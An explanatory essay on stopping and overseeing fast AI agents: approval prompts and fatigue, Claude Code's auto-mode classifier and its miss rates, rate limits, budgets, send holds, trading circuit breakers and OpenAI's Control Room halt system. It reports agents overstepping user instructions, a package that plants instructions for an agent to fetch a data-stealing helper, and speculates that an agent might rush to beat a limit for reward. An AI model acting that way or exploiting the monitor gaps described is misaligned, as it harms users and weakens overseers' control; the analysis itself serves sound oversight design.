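According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its teams confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the overseer responds too late, the result is at worst an unnecessary halt, though the process can still do harm during the 30 minutes.

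## Approvals, speed limits and automatic stops

If an overseer can't react in time to stop a harmful action, the agent can wait for approval before it acts, much as a step-synchronised simulator pauses the world until the policy has chosen an action. A refused action never starts, so stop latency no longer matters.

Waiting for approval makes the agent much slower. The shop's agent changes two records a second, so 50 actions take 25 seconds. If the owner spends five seconds approving each one, the work takes more than four and a half minutes, and the owner can do nothing else in that time. Approving only the one email among the 50 actions would take the total down to 30 seconds, but a rule or a program would have to pick out the email.

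The world also keeps changing while a person decides whether to approve an action. A ticket price can rise while the agent waits for approval, just as it can while the agent reasons. An approved action therefore needs the same last-moment check as any other action based on an old observation.

### How people use approval prompts

For most of its history, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, the time the agent works between starting and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

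New users turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Few look like emergency stops. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

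The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These stops don't require anyone to react quickly, but they depend on the agent recognising when it is unsure.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone is not alarming. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Users usually see one plan for a whole task, whereas they can see a hundred permission prompts a day.

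In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task, and partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, and it has little to do with reaction time, because the testers could take as long as they liked.

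The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result is bad enough that requiring approval for every action is hard to defend as a safeguard for long sessions.

### Letting a program approve

Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most plans since August 2026, gives the approver's job to a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions:

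1. Reading and searching files need no check, because they change nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and access to websites, goes to the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews it again with longer reasoning before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

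On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second look raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite its history.

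The classifier missed a smaller share of the dangerous actions in other sets:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |

In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Adding those people's reviews to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A careful reviewer might raise it much more. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command, and it recommends manual review for changes to important live systems.

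Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals data, but the download command looks routine. A classifier that judges commands one at a time would have trouble detecting the threat.

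When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop, even if the user is asleep. It then asks the user or, if it is running with no user to ask, the program ends.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The feature is meant to reduce interruptions, but fewer interruptions also give people fewer chances to notice what the classifier missed.

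### What a person can follow in real time

People who stop approving each step can still watch the agent work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that watching is even harder than checking the work afterwards, because the observer has just as much to read and has to finish before the next mistake. They write that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell when to press it.

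In one test, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher checked a simple plot of the two front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong. Checking the plot takes a glance, whereas reading the agent's code could take an hour.

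Some errors don't show in the plot. For example, Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame. The laboratory also examined its agents' work after each run instead of watching them continuously, so these observations concern what an expert can recognise and don't measure how quickly anyone can step in.

### Speed limits and budgets

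A speed limit gives the overseer time by reducing the number of actions the agent completes before a stop takes effect. That number is the agent's action rate multiplied by the stop latency. The limit slows every task, including those that go well. It also can't be used when the agent has to keep up with physical events. A walking robot, for example, falls over if it moves its legs at a tenth of the normal rate.

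Limiting the number of records changed, emails sent or dollars spent is safer than limiting the number of commands, because one command can have many effects. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster). A limit of one command every ten seconds would hardly have helped if one command covered them all. Several agents working for one user also need a shared limit, because ten agents that each stay within their own limits can do ten times the damage of one.

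A budget caps the total instead of the rate. Passi and Singh list budgets for computing time and tool calls among the controls that a user can set before a run. At one action every ten seconds, an agent with a budget of 200 actions stops after about 33 minutes, even if the user is asleep. It also stops if the work is going well, so users will be tempted to set the budget high.

EU rules for automated trading require a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

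None of these limits protects against a single action that does all the damage, such as sending an email with a customer database attached, because one email is within any reasonable speed limit.

### Holding and undoing

A holding period covers some of those actions. The agent's email waits in a queue for a fixed time before it is sent, and the user can cancel it until then. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, with a delay of up to 30 seconds.

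Suppose an agent sends q irreversible messages per second, the stop latency is L seconds and each message is held for H seconds before it goes out. Then q × (L − H) messages get out before the stop, or zero if H is at least L. The shop's agent sends one email every 25 seconds and takes a minute to stop. Without a hold, 2.4 wrong emails get out on average. A 30-second hold halves that, and a 60-second hold reduces it to zero. The stop must also empty the queue, or the mail program will send the waiting messages after the agent has halted.

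The hold also delays every good email, though this matters less if few actions need a hold. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a model that judged each call separately and often couldn't determine what happened to the call's result. But at that rate, if irreversible actions occur at random, a run of 87 actions is more likely than not to contain at least one.

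Holding an action doesn't work when the action must happen quickly, such as catching a falling stick or entering a login code before it expires. An action can also become outdated while it is held. A reply promising a customer the last item in stock may be true when the agent writes it but no longer true an hour later.

With undo, the agent acts at once and the overseer can reverse the result later. This is why auto mode lets edits inside a project through without a check. Undo needs a record of the earlier state, which takes little space for text files but a lot for a large database. Undo also works only on things the user controls, so restoring a deleted file doesn't help if a customer has already received the wrong one.

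Stock exchanges can cancel trades, but only when their rules allow it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but they did not cancel sales made at 50 per cent below the earlier price.

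### What trading shows about automatic stops

For decades, trading firms have used programs that act faster than people, so they provide the longest record of what happens when a stop fails. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large broker, describes the best-documented case.

Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a now-abandoned function, and on the eighth server it still did. That function broke large orders into small ones but no longer kept track of when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders.

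While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million, an average of roughly $170,000 a second.

From about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them as they arrived. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had no automatic control to stop trading when the account exceeded it.

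Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, before they had understood the fault. Those servers began to run the old function too. A working limit would have stopped the orders before anybody had to diagnose the fault, although Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

An automatic stop worked during the flash crash. According to the September 2010 joint report by the Commission and the US futures regulator, a large automated sale of stock-index futures helped start the fall. The selling program adjusted its speed to trading volume, without regard to price or time. The futures fell more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

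A five-second pause is too short for most people to do anything useful, but long enough for programs to cancel old orders and for new buyers to appear. The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing fits well.

Circuit breakers apply the same idea to the whole market. Under the current US rules, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent, again if it falls 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. A circuit breaker makes everybody wait at once, so it gives people time that stopping one agent doesn't.

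The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but did not fall 13 per cent on any of them. This is encouraging, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

Halts can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the breaker. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. On 24 August 2015, rules that pause trading in single securities for five minutes caused 1,278 halts in 471 US stocks and funds. Trading in many of them paused repeatedly, which made it hard to work out what funds holding them were worth.

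An agent trying to finish a task could react to a threshold in a similar way without bad intent. If training rewards completed work and a daily limit is about to stop the agent, hurrying earns the agent more reward. There appear to be no experiments on this.

### Motor reflexes and halted models

The simplest automatic stops measure one physical quantity. Javed and colleagues' Atari-playing robots have a reflex that cuts a motor's torque when its current rises above a threshold. A jammed joystick raises the current, so the reflex can work without the camera, the policy or a person. But it can't detect a mistake that leaves the current normal, such as moving the joystick the wrong way.

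A language model has no such simple quantity to measure, so OpenAI separates detecting a problem from stopping the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a detection system in which small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model output it covers.

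Stopping is the job of Control Room, the system that halts output within 35 seconds of a decision. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, it works as follows:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
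3. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the software doesn't have to check each one again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This addresses failures like the one in September 2026, when an automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for hours. But it also means a fault in one system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs.

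Refusing by default suits a training job, which can usually resume later. It would be dangerous for a robot carrying somebody downstairs.

At two actions per second, an agent completes 70 actions in the 35 seconds the switch takes. At Knight's rate of trading, it would complete more than 50,000. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If these steps take the full hour, the switch adds only about 1 per cent to the delay. The monitors can also pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, which removes most of that hour.

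Refusing further output presumably doesn't end a program the model has already started. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, among its safeguards during research. A sandbox limits the damage during the 35 seconds and the much longer time before anybody gives the order.

### Stop functions in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". They should also be aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is similar to the problem with approval prompts.

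The article sets no time limit. A system that halts in a tenth of a second and one that takes a minute could both comply, depending on what they do. A single limit for everything from exam grading to medical devices would make little sense, but without a limit for each use, a developer can install a stop button and never measure how long it takes to stop the system.

Under EU machinery law, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if having one wouldn't shorten the stopping time or otherwise help to deal with the danger.

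Trading law requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At Knight's rate, a firm would make about 7,500 trades in that time, so the rules also require automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders, which take effect before an order reaches the market.
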